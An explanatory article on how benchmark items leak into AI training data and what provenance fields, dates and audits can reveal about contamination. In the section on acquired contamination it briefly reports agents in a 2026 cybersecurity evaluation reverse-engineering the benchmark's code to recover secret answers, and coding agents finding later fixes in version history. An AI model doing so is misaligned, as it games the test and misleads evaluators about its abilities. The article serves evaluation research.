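# Provenance and Contamination-Risk Records for AI Benchmark Items

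## How test items reach training data, and what an item record holds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Each question or task is an item, and it comes with a reference answer or a grader, which is a program or second model that marks the response. An item could be a multiple-choice question on organic chemistry, or a software bug with the tests that a repair has to pass. A developer runs its model on every item and publishes the percentage the model gets right, which others read as a measure of what the model can do.

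That reading assumes the model worked out the answers. But language models learn from very large collections of text, which may include benchmark items, since benchmarks are often public. If an item was in the collection, the model may have answered it correctly only because it had seen the question before. One response is to attach an item record to each item. The record holds structured data on the item's source, its dates, how far it has spread on the web, what hidden marks it carries, and how likely it is to have reached training data.

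### How developers gather training data

The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its Olmo 3 models along with the models, which makes them a good example to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of them. The team took its web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Filters for spam, repetition and language left about 38.7 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. The team also added academic PDFs, of which its own crawler had collected 238 million, as well as code from GitHub, mathematics pages and Wikipedia. This is too much text for people to read, so programs sorted the web pages by topic and estimated quality, and the team repeated the best-rated ones up to seven times.

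Midtraining follows, with a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected material. This material is heavy on mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs, and other models generated much of it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. For Olmo 3's Instruct version, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports 2 million prompts with responses for the model to imitate, 260,000 pairs of a preferred and a less preferred response, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Commercial developers use the same broad kinds of material but publish far less about it. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists the training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models and possibly some user data.

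Test items can enter training data at any of these stages. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* that many benchmark authors build their questions from web text and then publish the benchmark on the web, where the next crawl can collect it. Other items enter because people make training data from benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues found that Flan, an existing collection of instruction examples, consists of templates filled with benchmark data. Some of the material they had gathered for midtraining contained complete validation or test sets.

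An outsider cannot tell from the score alone whether a model solved an item or had seen it before, but the model's written working sometimes reveals that it had seen the item. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model in November 2025, gives an example from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The question asks for a probability as a fraction in lowest terms, then for the sum of its numerator and denominator. The model correctly counted 27,904 favourable cases out of 32,768, wrongly subtracted one, and ended with "27903 + 32768 = 237". The true sum is 60,671, but 237 is the right answer because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization, and its search of the training data found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers that models had written.

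### What counts as contamination

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) observe in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that the field has no agreed definition of contamination. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) adopt a narrow one in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*: "any leakage of the evaluation data within the training data". They separate cases where only the question leaked from cases where the answer leaked with it. This distinction is worth keeping because a question without its answer gives a model much less to recall.

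Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, define contamination more widely, as information about the answer reaching a model by a route other than the ability under test. The term "leakage" is then best kept for the escape of the item itself. Applying the wider definition requires first saying what the test is meant to measure. For a trivia quiz meant to measure how much a model has read, having read the relevant encyclopedia article is the ability under test, but the same article would spoil a test of reasoning from evidence. This extra step seems worthwhile because, under the narrow definition, many items would count as uncontaminated even though a model could have read their answers elsewhere.

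Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes, based on whether the information arrives during training or during the test run and, if during training, what it is about.

In direct contamination, the training data contains the item itself, for instance because a crawler collected a public benchmark along with its answer key. Translations and rewordings of the item also count. Contamination is direct if withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. Testing a model can also cause direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that evaluations of closed models through web interfaces had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

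Derivative contamination occurs when training data includes the source document used to write a test item. Suppose a hospital group writes a private clinical genomics benchmark from published case reports. The group never shares the questions, but the case reports appear in ordinary web crawls, and a model trained on those crawls can answer by recalling which gene each report named.

A later event can also reveal the answer (the temporal route). For example, an item might ask which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence available at some earlier date. If researchers have since found the gene, a model whose training data extend past the discovery can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

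In the distributional route, a new item follows a pattern so common in training data that the model can answer it without the reasoning, even though no particular document is involved. Angulo and colleagues give the example of models that do well on newly written arithmetic word problems but often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They set no threshold for the drop in score, but they ask evaluators to decide on the changes before scoring and to report results for both the original and the changed items.

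Acquired contamination happens during the test. A coding agent fixing a bug may look through the project's version history and find the fix that a human programmer made later. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents used the benchmark's published code to work out how it generated the secret string that served as the answer to each task. Tampering with the grader is a separate problem because it gives the model no information about the answer.

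Keeping a test set private blocks only the direct route. Even if the genomics questions are never released, the case reports are still public, the gene discovery is still in the newspapers, the word problem still resembles many others, and the version history is still in the agent's working folder. Angulo and colleagues claim only that the scheme covers the space it defines, and they note that nobody has yet tested it against a broad set of documented cases.

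### Decontamination and n-gram overlap

Developers try to clear test material out of their data before training, a step they call decontamination. The usual tool is n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and a long run that appears both in a test item and in a training document suggests copying. Take a ten-word sentence: "The Orrin ferry lost engine power twice in one week." A sentence of w words has w − n + 1 n-grams, so this one has six 5-grams:

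- the Orrin ferry lost engine
- Orrin ferry lost engine power
- ferry lost engine power twice
- lost engine power twice in
- engine power twice in one
- power twice in one week

A web page that quotes the sentence contains all six 5-grams, an overlap of 100 per cent. Changing "engine" to "motor" removes five of the six, because "engine" appears in all but the last. The paraphrase "Two times within seven days, the motor of the Orrin boat cut out" keeps the meaning, but the longest run of words it shares with the original is "the Orrin", so the 5-gram overlap is zero.

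The choice of n is a compromise because short runs match stock phrases such as "which of the following is", while long runs miss lightly edited copies. According to Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI used runs of 8 words for GPT-2 and 13 for GPT-3, and Meta used 10 tokens for Llama 2. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped training documents that shared more than 40 per cent of their 20-token runs with an evaluation. It also removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs, but this rule would not remove a page that quoted a single item. The rephrased AIME questions still got through, and n-gram filters are generally weak at catching paraphrases.

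Removing contaminated data does not always lower benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same midtraining twice, once with the contaminated sources and once with clean versions. Scores on some benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD, were clearly lower after cleaning. The DROP result is hard to interpret because the cleaning also removed more than 60,000 of its legitimate training examples, so the model may have lost practice as well as leaked answers. All of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had leaked, yet the model scored higher on it after training on the clean data. The suggested explanation is that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Finding an item in the training data is therefore not enough to establish whether the score on it is too high.

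### From datasheets to item records

Developers carry out decontamination internally, where outsiders cannot check it, but a benchmark's author can document the items publicly. The practice of documenting data predates the current concern about contamination. Angulo and colleagues place their work in the tradition of data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, and datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. Both describe a dataset as a whole, which is too coarse here because items in one benchmark can have quite different histories. *AuDiR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, includes one item whose question, answer and explanation were already public in an older benchmark. *AuDiR* keeps the item in its reported totals and flags it as high risk. A description of the whole dataset could mention such an item, but a user who wants to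 drop it needs the flag on the item itself.

Test designers in education and psychology have long kept data on individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that AI evaluation should do the same, and offers a repository of more than 160,000 items with responses from 444 models. One objection is that publishing items alongside responses spreads the answers further. The paper addresses this problem and describes it as manageable.

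Several benchmarks' item records included contamination fields in 2026. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) gives each of its 505 questions a list of sources and a risk grade. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has more fields, with source labels, a reference date, hashes of the source, a template identifier, a risk tag and a review status for each of 1,200 items. The fields listed in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) include an exposure count and an identifier for groups of near-duplicate items.

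An invented item shows how such fields work together. Its question is: "The Orrin ferry lost engine power twice in one week. Engineers found seawater in the fuel filter. The ship's own tanks were sound, and the ferry had changed fuel supplier on Monday. Where did the seawater most likely get into the fuel?" The reference answer is "In the new supplier's storage tank, before delivery." The item is meant to test whether a model can reason from clues to a cause.

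| Field | Entry | Gives information about | Gives none about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Orrin Ferries, incident bulletin 4, 12 January 2026, paragraph 3, which also reports the chief engineer's suspicion of the supplier | Derivative route | Whether the item itself leaked |
| Derivation | An editor turned the paragraph into a question by hand, using a fault-finding template that 11 other items share | Distributional route | How common the pattern is in training data |
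| Date written | 20 February 2026 | Direct route: no earlier text can contain the item | Derivative and distributional routes, which can be older |
| Date published | 15 April 2026, without the answer | Direct route: the first day an ordinary crawl could collect it | Private leaks before that day |
| Date answered | 2 June 2026, when the official inquiry reported | Temporal route | Correct guesses in print before that day |
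| Exposure count | On 1 July 2026, three public web pages with the question, none with the answer | Direct route, and acquired route if the model can search | Private copies, and what developers collected |
| Mark | A canary string, meaning a unique random string, in the benchmark file | Direct route, where a copy kept the string | Copies without the string, and the other four routes |
| Risk label | Medium | The author's overall guess about training data | What any particular model trained on |
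| Reviewer | R2 checked the question on 3 March and the answer on 5 June 2026 | No route; shows who vouches for the other fields | All five routes |
| Hash | A fingerprint of question and answer, beginning 4be1 | No route; changes if anyone edits the text | All five routes |

The dates become useful when someone compares them with a model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer says it collected no training data. Suppose the cutoff is 28 February 2026. The inquiry had not reported by then, so the temporal route is closed. The direct route is also closed, unless a draft leaked in the week after the editor wrote it. But the bulletin had been public since January, and a model trained on it could repeat the chief engineer's suspicion without reasoning about fuel. With a cutoff of 31 August 2026, all four training routes are open.

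An exposure count based on web pages can differ from the number of times a model saw the question in training. A pipeline like the one behind Olmo 3 would merge three identical pages into one copy, and might then repeat that copy up to seven times if it rated the page highly.

The acquired route hardly appears in the table, because it depends on the test run. In July 2026, a model with a web browser could find the inquiry report within seconds, whatever its training cutoff, but the same model without a browser could not. The ferry question's writer cannot know whether an evaluator will give the model a browser, so Angulo and colleagues argue that this information belongs in a record published with the score.

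## Recording an item's source

The source field of an item record should let a stranger retrace the writer's steps from a document to a question. A complete entry has six parts:

- the document, identified closely enough for anyone to fetch the same version
- the passage in it that supports the reference answer, as a quotation or an exact location
- the licence under which the benchmark's author used the document
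- the date on which the author retrieved it, since web pages change
- the writer of the item, whether a person or a named version of a model
- the derivation, meaning how the writer got from the passage to the item

There are four main ways to derive an item. Copying keeps the wording of an existing question. Adapting changes the wording or numbers but keeps the structure. Writing from a concept takes only a fact or idea from the document and puts it in a newly worded question. With a template, a program fills the gaps in a fixed sentence. These methods can be combined. For example, the editor of the ferry question adapted a paragraph from the operator's bulletin using a shared template. An auditor needs to know how an item was derived to know what to look for. A text search can find the original of a copied item, but it will probably find nothing for an item written from a concept, even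 if a model was trained on the source document many times.

A full entry makes an item traceable, but it doesn't establish that the item is correct or unexposed. Anyone can check the reference answer against paragraph 3 of the ferry bulletin, but the bulletin only reports what the chief engineer suspected, which could be wrong. A precise pointer to a public bulletin is also evidence that a crawler could have collected it. Recording the source only as "company documents" would make the exposure harder to see without reducing it.

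### New questions from old textbooks

The questions in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* are easy to trace to their sources, but prior exposure is hard to rule out. Of the 505 questions, 262 come from Bjørlykke's textbook *Petroleum Geoscience*, 219 from Ellis and Singer's *Well Logging for Earth Scientists*, and 24 from open courseware at TU Delft. A program converted the material to text and split it into chunks, typically one chapter of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 5 to 12 questions from each chapter, each with four options and a rationale for the right answer. A final step checked each question's format and whether the chapter supported the answer.

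The instructions barred GPT-5.2 from copying or closely paraphrasing the books, because copyright protects expression but not the ideas behind it. They also required questions that a reader could answer without the chapter, though the author still had to rewrite 55 that contained phrases such as "according to the chapter". Each question carries a source identifier, title, chapter, licence and retrieval date, and all have the derivation "concept_based".

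A chapter reference is rather coarse, because someone who doubts an answer may have to search 15,000 tokens for the supporting passage. The author, a petrophysicist, compared two to five questions per chapter with the source and reviewed all 505 questions in batches. The final audit found one problem, a question whose source text used inconsistent units. No independent expert reviewed the questions.

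The author acknowledges that the textbooks may be in models' training data. Because GPT-5.2 put the questions in new words, an n-gram search for them would probably not flag either book. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether models were trained on the books. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 504 questions correctly, and 21.6 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by all 72 models tested. Models trained on these two textbooks might score this well, but so might models that learned the same geology from other sources.

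### Checking that the passage is there

If the source field includes a quotation, a program can check it. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) describes such an audit of Probity, a benchmark with 470 items. Each item pairs a company's financing document, filed with the US securities regulator, with a question about one clause. Alam read the filings and recorded each answer with a supporting quotation and a pointer to the filing. Alam did not use a model to write the answers, because the models under test might make the same mistakes and be marked correct. FormationEval runs this risk because GPT-5.2 wrote its questions. Chat versions of GPT-5.2 scored up to 97.4 per cent on them.

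The models taking the Probity test see only a window, a short extract from the filing. The audit therefore looked for each quotation in both the filing and the window, and 36 items failed at least one check. Of these, 31 failed only the window check, 2 failed only the filing check, and 3 failed both. The audit found 416 of the quotations in the filings, established that 5 were missing, and could not check the other 49.

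An item's evidence can be present even when the quotation is missing. Of the 34 items that failed the window check, Alam classed 17 as lacking the evidence. The answer to each of the other 17 was an ownership percentage that Alam had calculated, so no document contained it word for word, but the window held both numbers needed. A closer look showed that the window also held a full calculation for 4 of the items classed as lacking evidence.

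From this experience came eight checks for authors to run before releasing a benchmark:

1. Find each source document by its content, never by its filename.
2. Confirm that the supporting quotation is in the document.
3. Confirm that it is also in the extract the model will see.
4. Report how many items the audit could not check.
5. Give a specific reason for each rejection.
6. Make sure the checking program accepts items known to be good.
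7. Separate missing evidence from answers that need a calculation.
8. Before testing a repair, write down what result would count as success.

An early version of the audit program looked up filings by item identifier, but the files were named by company and filing numbers, so it never opened the filings for 150 items and gave no warning. It also wrongly flagged 8 items because their quotations joined separate passages with an ellipsis or similar mark.

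Models gave less stable answers to the flagged items. Twelve model configurations answered each question 20 times. For flagged items, the answer changed at least once in 25.5 per cent of configuration-item pairs, compared with 8.7 per cent for clean items. To test whether the models were guessing because the evidence was missing, Alam re-cut the windows of 10 items so that they contained the quotation. The rate fell from 26.7 to 20.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance and that missed the target of 16.1 per cent set in advance. This small experiment gives no good reason to blame the missing passages for the instability, but an item that asks for something outside its window is defective either way.

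A wrong answer can pass the audit because it can come with a genuine quotation. On 7 items that had passed, all or all but one of the configurations agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Alam reread the filings, judged all 7 questions ambiguous and dropped them. No second person has labelled the items. The licence is also unsettled because the release includes 1,145 full filings, which Alam does not claim a right to redistribute. Companies write the filings, and the regulator only hosts them.

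### Matching an item to its generator

Items made from templates allow a stricter check, because the program that produced an item can produce it again. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests models on sensor recordings from industrial robots, using 69,691 questions that a program generated from 21 templates. The team also released a smaller set of 102 questions with expert solutions. For this set only, each question had to match an entry in the official generator's output byte for byte after digit normalisation. The team excluded any question that a person had written by hand at any point, however well formed. It recorded each question's dataset, recording identifier and extract position so that others can rebuild the item from the released data.

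An exact match establishes where an item's wording came from, but the answer must be checked separately. An independent solver who could not see the stored answers worked through 20 of the questions and reached the stored answer on 19. The generator also guards against the defect in Probity's windows. In pilot runs, some randomly placed extracts missed the fault that the question asked about, so the generator now picks extracts that should include it and stores the selection rule with the item's provenance.

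To limit contamination, the team keeps 15 per cent of the questions private. It selects them by recording, so every question about a private recording is also private. This gives more protection than hiding only the questions, because a model cannot have trained on the source recordings either.

However, the protection is weaker at the benchmark's highest level, where models diagnose a fault and recommend a repair. Many of the reference answers come from robot makers' manuals, which a model may have read in training. GPT-5.1 came first at this level with 21.5 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which led on the other levels, came fourth with 15.9 per cent. *FactoryBench* conjectures that GPT-5.1 had seen more industrial documentation, and acknowledges that the scores mix knowledge of a particular manual with the ability to reason from signals.

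### Public evidence behind a private benchmark

Cases like the hospital group's private genomics benchmark are common. Angulo and colleagues consider derivative contamination endemic to expert fields such as clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity, where benchmark authors depend on publicly documented answers. Their sample disclosure for a genomics benchmark marks direct contamination as "controlled" because the scored questions are not public with their answers, but marks derivative contamination as "not_controlled" because the questions come from indexed case reports. Someone who read only the direct contamination entry would trust the score too much.

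Evaluators rarely disclose what they did about source documents. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 documents, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and found that none reported this fully and only 11 per cent mentioned it at all.

How much public sources raise scores is harder to establish. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built medical questions from published case reports. In their pilot study, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0 per cent on cases within its knowledge base and nearly 10 points lower on cases published after its cutoff. They attribute the gap to both contamination and outdated knowledge, but the pilot cannot separate the two. GPT-5 may have been trained on the older reports, and the newer cases may have required medical knowledge it lacked.

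Where training data are public, source identifiers can provide more direct evidence. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit by Zhang and colleagues of benchmarks that ask about images of tumour tissue. The benchmarks and several public training sets drew on the same pool of patients, from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The auditors traced case identifiers and found that one training set covered 92.3 per cent of the cases in one benchmark and all the test cases in another. WSI-LLaVA, a model whose training data included the overlapping cases from the first benchmark, scored higher on questions about patients in its training data than on that benchmark's clean questions. A text search could easily miss such overlap because two questions about the same patient may share no wording.

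Outsiders cannot trace identifiers in this way for most commercial models. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that overlap with web-scale data is only circumstantial evidence that a particular model trained on the material. The hospital group could therefore say that its case reports were public, but not that a given model had trained on them.

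Benchmark developers can make questions harder to answer from memory. Angulo and colleagues recommend using new cases where feasible, and items whose answer no single source states, so the model has to combine evidence. A genomics question might require the symptoms from one report and a laboratory result from another. Its source field would then need to list passages from both reports. Alam also recommends listing several passages when an answer needs a calculation.

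### When knowledge of the source is fair

As with the trivia quiz, having read the source can be part of the ability under test. FormationEval's questions were meant to be answerable from general knowledge of the field. A geologist who had learned the concepts from Bjørlykke's textbook would not be cheating, and neither would a model. If the model could repeat the textbook's statements but not apply them, its score would be misleading, but no one could tell this from the source field alone.

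Whether the genomics benchmark score is a fair guide for the hospital depends on how doctors will use the model. If they will use it to look up known links between genes and diseases, its memory of the case reports is useful and the score is a fair guide. If they will use it on patients with conditions nobody has described, that memory inflates the score. The items and their source fields are identical either way, so the record should also state what each item is meant to test. An entry might read, "Tests diagnosis from evidence. The cited report names the gene."

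Probity tests whether a model can read the extract it is given, not whether it remembers the filing from training. When the extract contains the answer, reading is hard to distinguish from recall. The defective items, which Alam excluded from the main results, could help separate the two. If a model reliably gives an exact dollar amount that its extract neither contains nor allows it to calculate, it has probably seen the filing before.

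## Recording when an item was written, published and answered

The questions in FormationEval are recent, but the textbooks they are based on are much older, so a single "creation date" could mislead an evaluator. The dates that matter are when someone wrote the item, when it first became public, and when its answer became knowable. These can fall in almost any order. Whoever writes a mathematics contest problem usually knows the answer before the contest, while an open research problem can be public for decades before anyone solves it.

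The ferry question was written on 20 February 2026, published on 15 April and answered on 2 June. The table shows what an evaluator can conclude from different training cutoffs. The last row covers a different question, written in March 2026 about an accident that investigators had explained in 2019.

| Training cutoff | Where it falls | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Before the editor wrote the question | The model did not train on the question or the inquiry's finding. It may have trained on the January bulletin. |
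| 31 March 2026 | After writing, before publication | The same, unless a draft leaked. |
| 15 May 2026 | After publication, before the answer | The model may have trained on the question and on other people's guesses, but not on the finding. |
| 31 August 2026 | After the answer | The dates rule nothing out. |
| 31 January 2026 (accident question) | Before writing, long after the answer | The wording is new to the model, but the answer may not be. |

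An archived web page can confirm when an item became public, but usually only the author can vouch for when it was written. Deciding the answer date takes judgement, because evidence can build up before anyone makes an official finding.

The same item can be safe for testing one model but not another. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason despite distractions, compares contest dates with the release dates of its starting models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out in September 2024 and two Qwen3 models in August 2025. All three came out after AIME 2024 and before AIME 2026. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, so it can serve as an unseen test only for the Qwen2.5 model.

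### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) used publication dates to look for contamination. They collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, and treated the contest date as each problem's release date. They then looked for a drop in each model's success rate around its training cutoff, or around the model's own release date if the developer had not published a cutoff.

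A DeepSeek base model solved about 60 per cent of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, a programming site, but almost none from September, the month the model was released. The score of Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, fell from 36.5 to 28.3 per cent on problems from February 2024 onward. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023, around its stated cutoff. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, showed no drastic change. Scores on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly level for all models. The AtCoder scores make it less likely that the affected models did worse just because newer problems were harder, and suggest that their training data covered LeetCode more heavily.

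Evaluators use date splits in two ways. Some report only the score on newer items, as an estimate free of contamination. Others treat a higher score on older items as a sign that the model trained on them. The full argument has four premises:

1. The stated cutoff is accurate.
2. No later training stage added newer data.
3. The newer items have no older near-copies.
4. The older and newer items are equally hard.

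Concluding that a score on newer items is uncontaminated requires only premises 1 to 3, but attributing a gap between scores on older and newer items to contamination also requires premise 4.

### How accurate stated cutoffs are

If a model's training data runs past its stated cutoff, items that look safe may be contaminated. If the model's knowledge ends before the stated cutoff, the evaluator merely discards some usable items.

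*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual training cutoff may be up to a few months later than the stated one. Developers do not intend stated cutoffs for separating training data from test data, so the paper advises against treating them as guarantees. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided the developer does not add newer information afterwards, for example through the system prompt.

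Researchers often find that a model's knowledge ends earlier than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that this "effective cutoff" also differs between parts of the same model's training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ends in September 2023, and lists the developer's stated cutoff as July 2024. When prompted for its cutoff, the model output September 2021.

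Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured when models' knowledge ends, using multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. For numerical facts, they used only questions where repeating the previous month's value would give a wrong answer, to avoid rewarding a model for assuming that nothing had changed. They defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matched its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's ended in mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023.

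Treating everything after mid-2021 as new to Llama would still be risky. A model could recall a major news event but not a month-end share price, which appears on far fewer web pages. The cautious choice is to use the later of the stated and measured cutoffs.

### Newer data from later training stages

If a model's training cutoff covers only pretraining, its midtraining or post-training data may include newer material. A developer can also update a hosted model after release. Outsiders may not be able to see either change. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights from before the test was published.

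Testing a closed model soon after an item is published reduces the risk that the model has trained on it. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on new mathematics contests within hours or at most a few days of each contest. They acknowledge that a developer could in theory have updated its model in that time, but point out that adding new training data normally takes much longer. Their leaderboard flags any model released after the contest. A developer's later run on the same problems would lack the protection of prompt testing, even if the developer reported the same training cutoff.

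### New questions with old answers

A new contest can contain problems that have already been published. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to search for earlier versions of the problems in two 2025 contests. They found similar versions online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Most of the nine were easier problems, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. But the contest date was the wrong publication date for those nine, and a search can miss older copies that are worded differently.

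Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, raise a broader objection: even a question with no earlier version can test an old fact, as the accident question does. Their solution is to build items from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. A program carries out the steps:

1. Take facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as a subject, a relation and an object, with start and end dates. One such fact is that Lionel Messi is a member of the sports team Paris Saint-Germain.
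2. Group the facts by subject and relation, and sort each group by start date.
3. Keep those whose object changed after the cutoff. Messi's entry changed to Inter Miami on 15 July 2023. Drop any change that returned to the old value, such as a player rejoining a former club.
4. Find a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, and check that its summary names both subject and object.
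5. Fill in a question template and give the model the article to read. In the multiple-choice version, one wrong option is the outdated answer.

Harder versions add irrelevant articles or link several facts, for example by asking who coaches Messi's team. Human checkers judged 96.7 per cent of the answers to the basic questions to be correct.

Wu and colleagues used the same method to make items from before and after the cutoffs of 12 models. Most models scored lower on the items from after their cutoffs. Mistral Nemo's correct answers fell from 91.0 to 85.5 per cent, while its outdated answers rose from 6.4 to 13.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. But the article in the prompt contains the answer, so some of the drop may come from a conflict between the article and what the model had already learned. The rise in outdated answers fits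 this explanation too.

The claim that these items are "strictly contamination-free" also depends on the dates. Clubs often announce a transfer before the player's official start date, so the answer may have been public while Wikidata still listed the old team. The method only works for facts that change, and Wu and colleagues did not extend it to tasks such as programming, where it is hard to identify exactly what knowledge a problem requires.

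### Why old and new items may differ in difficulty

Contest problems vary in difficulty from year to year, but human results can help correct for this. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests with human scores at the same percentile in each year. Many models did 10 to 20 per cent better on AIME 2024 than the human results implied, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40 per cent better. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so perhaps less common in training data.

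A gap that isn't adjusted for difficulty is harder to interpret. On a benchmark of mathematical proofs, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. The gap was 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. The paper treats these gaps as signs of contamination, but the later problems may have been harder. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the benchmark, came after all three models' cutoffs.

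Even when earlier and later items are equally difficult for people, a model's scores may fall with time without it having seen any of the answers, because it legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff than about later events. Zhang and Stadie (2026) demonstrated this with five leading models in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They used only forecasting questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split them into earlier and later halves. Four of the five models scored so much better on the earlier half that they failed a standard contamination check, although none could have trained on the outcomes.

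Zhang and Stadie also proved that an evaluator cannot tell from scores alone how much leaked answers helped. Let m be a model's average error on questions from before its cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then m = m₀ − L, where m₀ is the error the model would have made using only legitimate information, and L is the reduction due to leakage. An evaluator observes only m, so if m is 0.15, m₀ could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and L anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions would not narrow this range.

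A sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff suggests leakage, assuming that its ability without leaked answers changes gradually and its exposure to answers stops at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied this test to LiveCodeBench, using models with 2025 cutoffs as a baseline. GPT-4o's relative success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher in the 160 days before its October 2023 cutoff than in the 160 days after. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jump at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates they tested. This is better evidence of contamination than a before-and-after gap alone, because a gradual decline would not produce a jump at each model's own cutoff.

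### Why the absence of a drop proves little

*InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, found no sudden change in six recent models' scores by problem date. It reports each model's average score on all problems from a given year onward, then moves the starting year forward. But each average includes every later year, so this method tends to turn a sudden drop into a gradual slope.

The way questions are written can also hide a drop in scores after a model's cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared over 26 months. Eight models scored on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers newer than their cutoffs. The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from paper abstracts, and scores on these mostly did drop. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 48.1 to 42.9 per cent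 on one set, while three models fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points on another.

Rewording had a similar effect on programming problems. When a model rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. The rewording may have kept the two models from recalling the originals. For the science questions, the team raises another possibility, that newer papers produced easier questions.

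A small experiment supports the first explanation. The team took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 per cent of the model-written ones. If a model wrote the questions, a flat score across the cutoff is weak evidence of clean data, so an evaluator needs the derivation field as well as the dates.

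### Benchmarks that replace their items

Some benchmark teams keep adding new items so that evaluators don't have to rely on old ones. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) drew the questions in *LiveBench* from recent contests, research papers, news articles and datasets. Each update replaced about a sixth of the roughly 1,000 questions, and the newest questions stayed private for a month. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, describes the same monthly replacement rate.

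A recent benchmark update can include older questions. LiveBench's mathematics questions came from contests up to 11 months old, with the wording and answer order changed. A record for such a question should therefore give the dates of both the original contest and the rewrite.

MathArena has moved from contests to research mathematics because models had become too good at the contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes ArXivMath, monthly sets of questions based on new papers, each retired after three months. A model selects papers and drafts questions, and a person reviews them. Each edition takes about $100 in model use and a day of human work, but the team had to skip July 2026 for lack of funding.

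In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that solved a problem earlier work had posed as open. Old copies of these questions do little harm because they were public before anyone knew the answer. The team also reports that a model nearly always scores about the same on editions from before and after its release, and takes this as evidence that the team's precautions work. Given the *Test of Time* results, these similar scores are weaker evidence than the recent answer dates, because a model drafted these questions too.

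### Forecasting the past

The answer date matters most when a test asks for a prediction. In a backtest, an evaluator asks a model to forecast a past event as if it had not happened yet. This adds a fourth date, the as-of date, which is the latest date of any information the model may use. A model whose training cutoff is later than the outcome may recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

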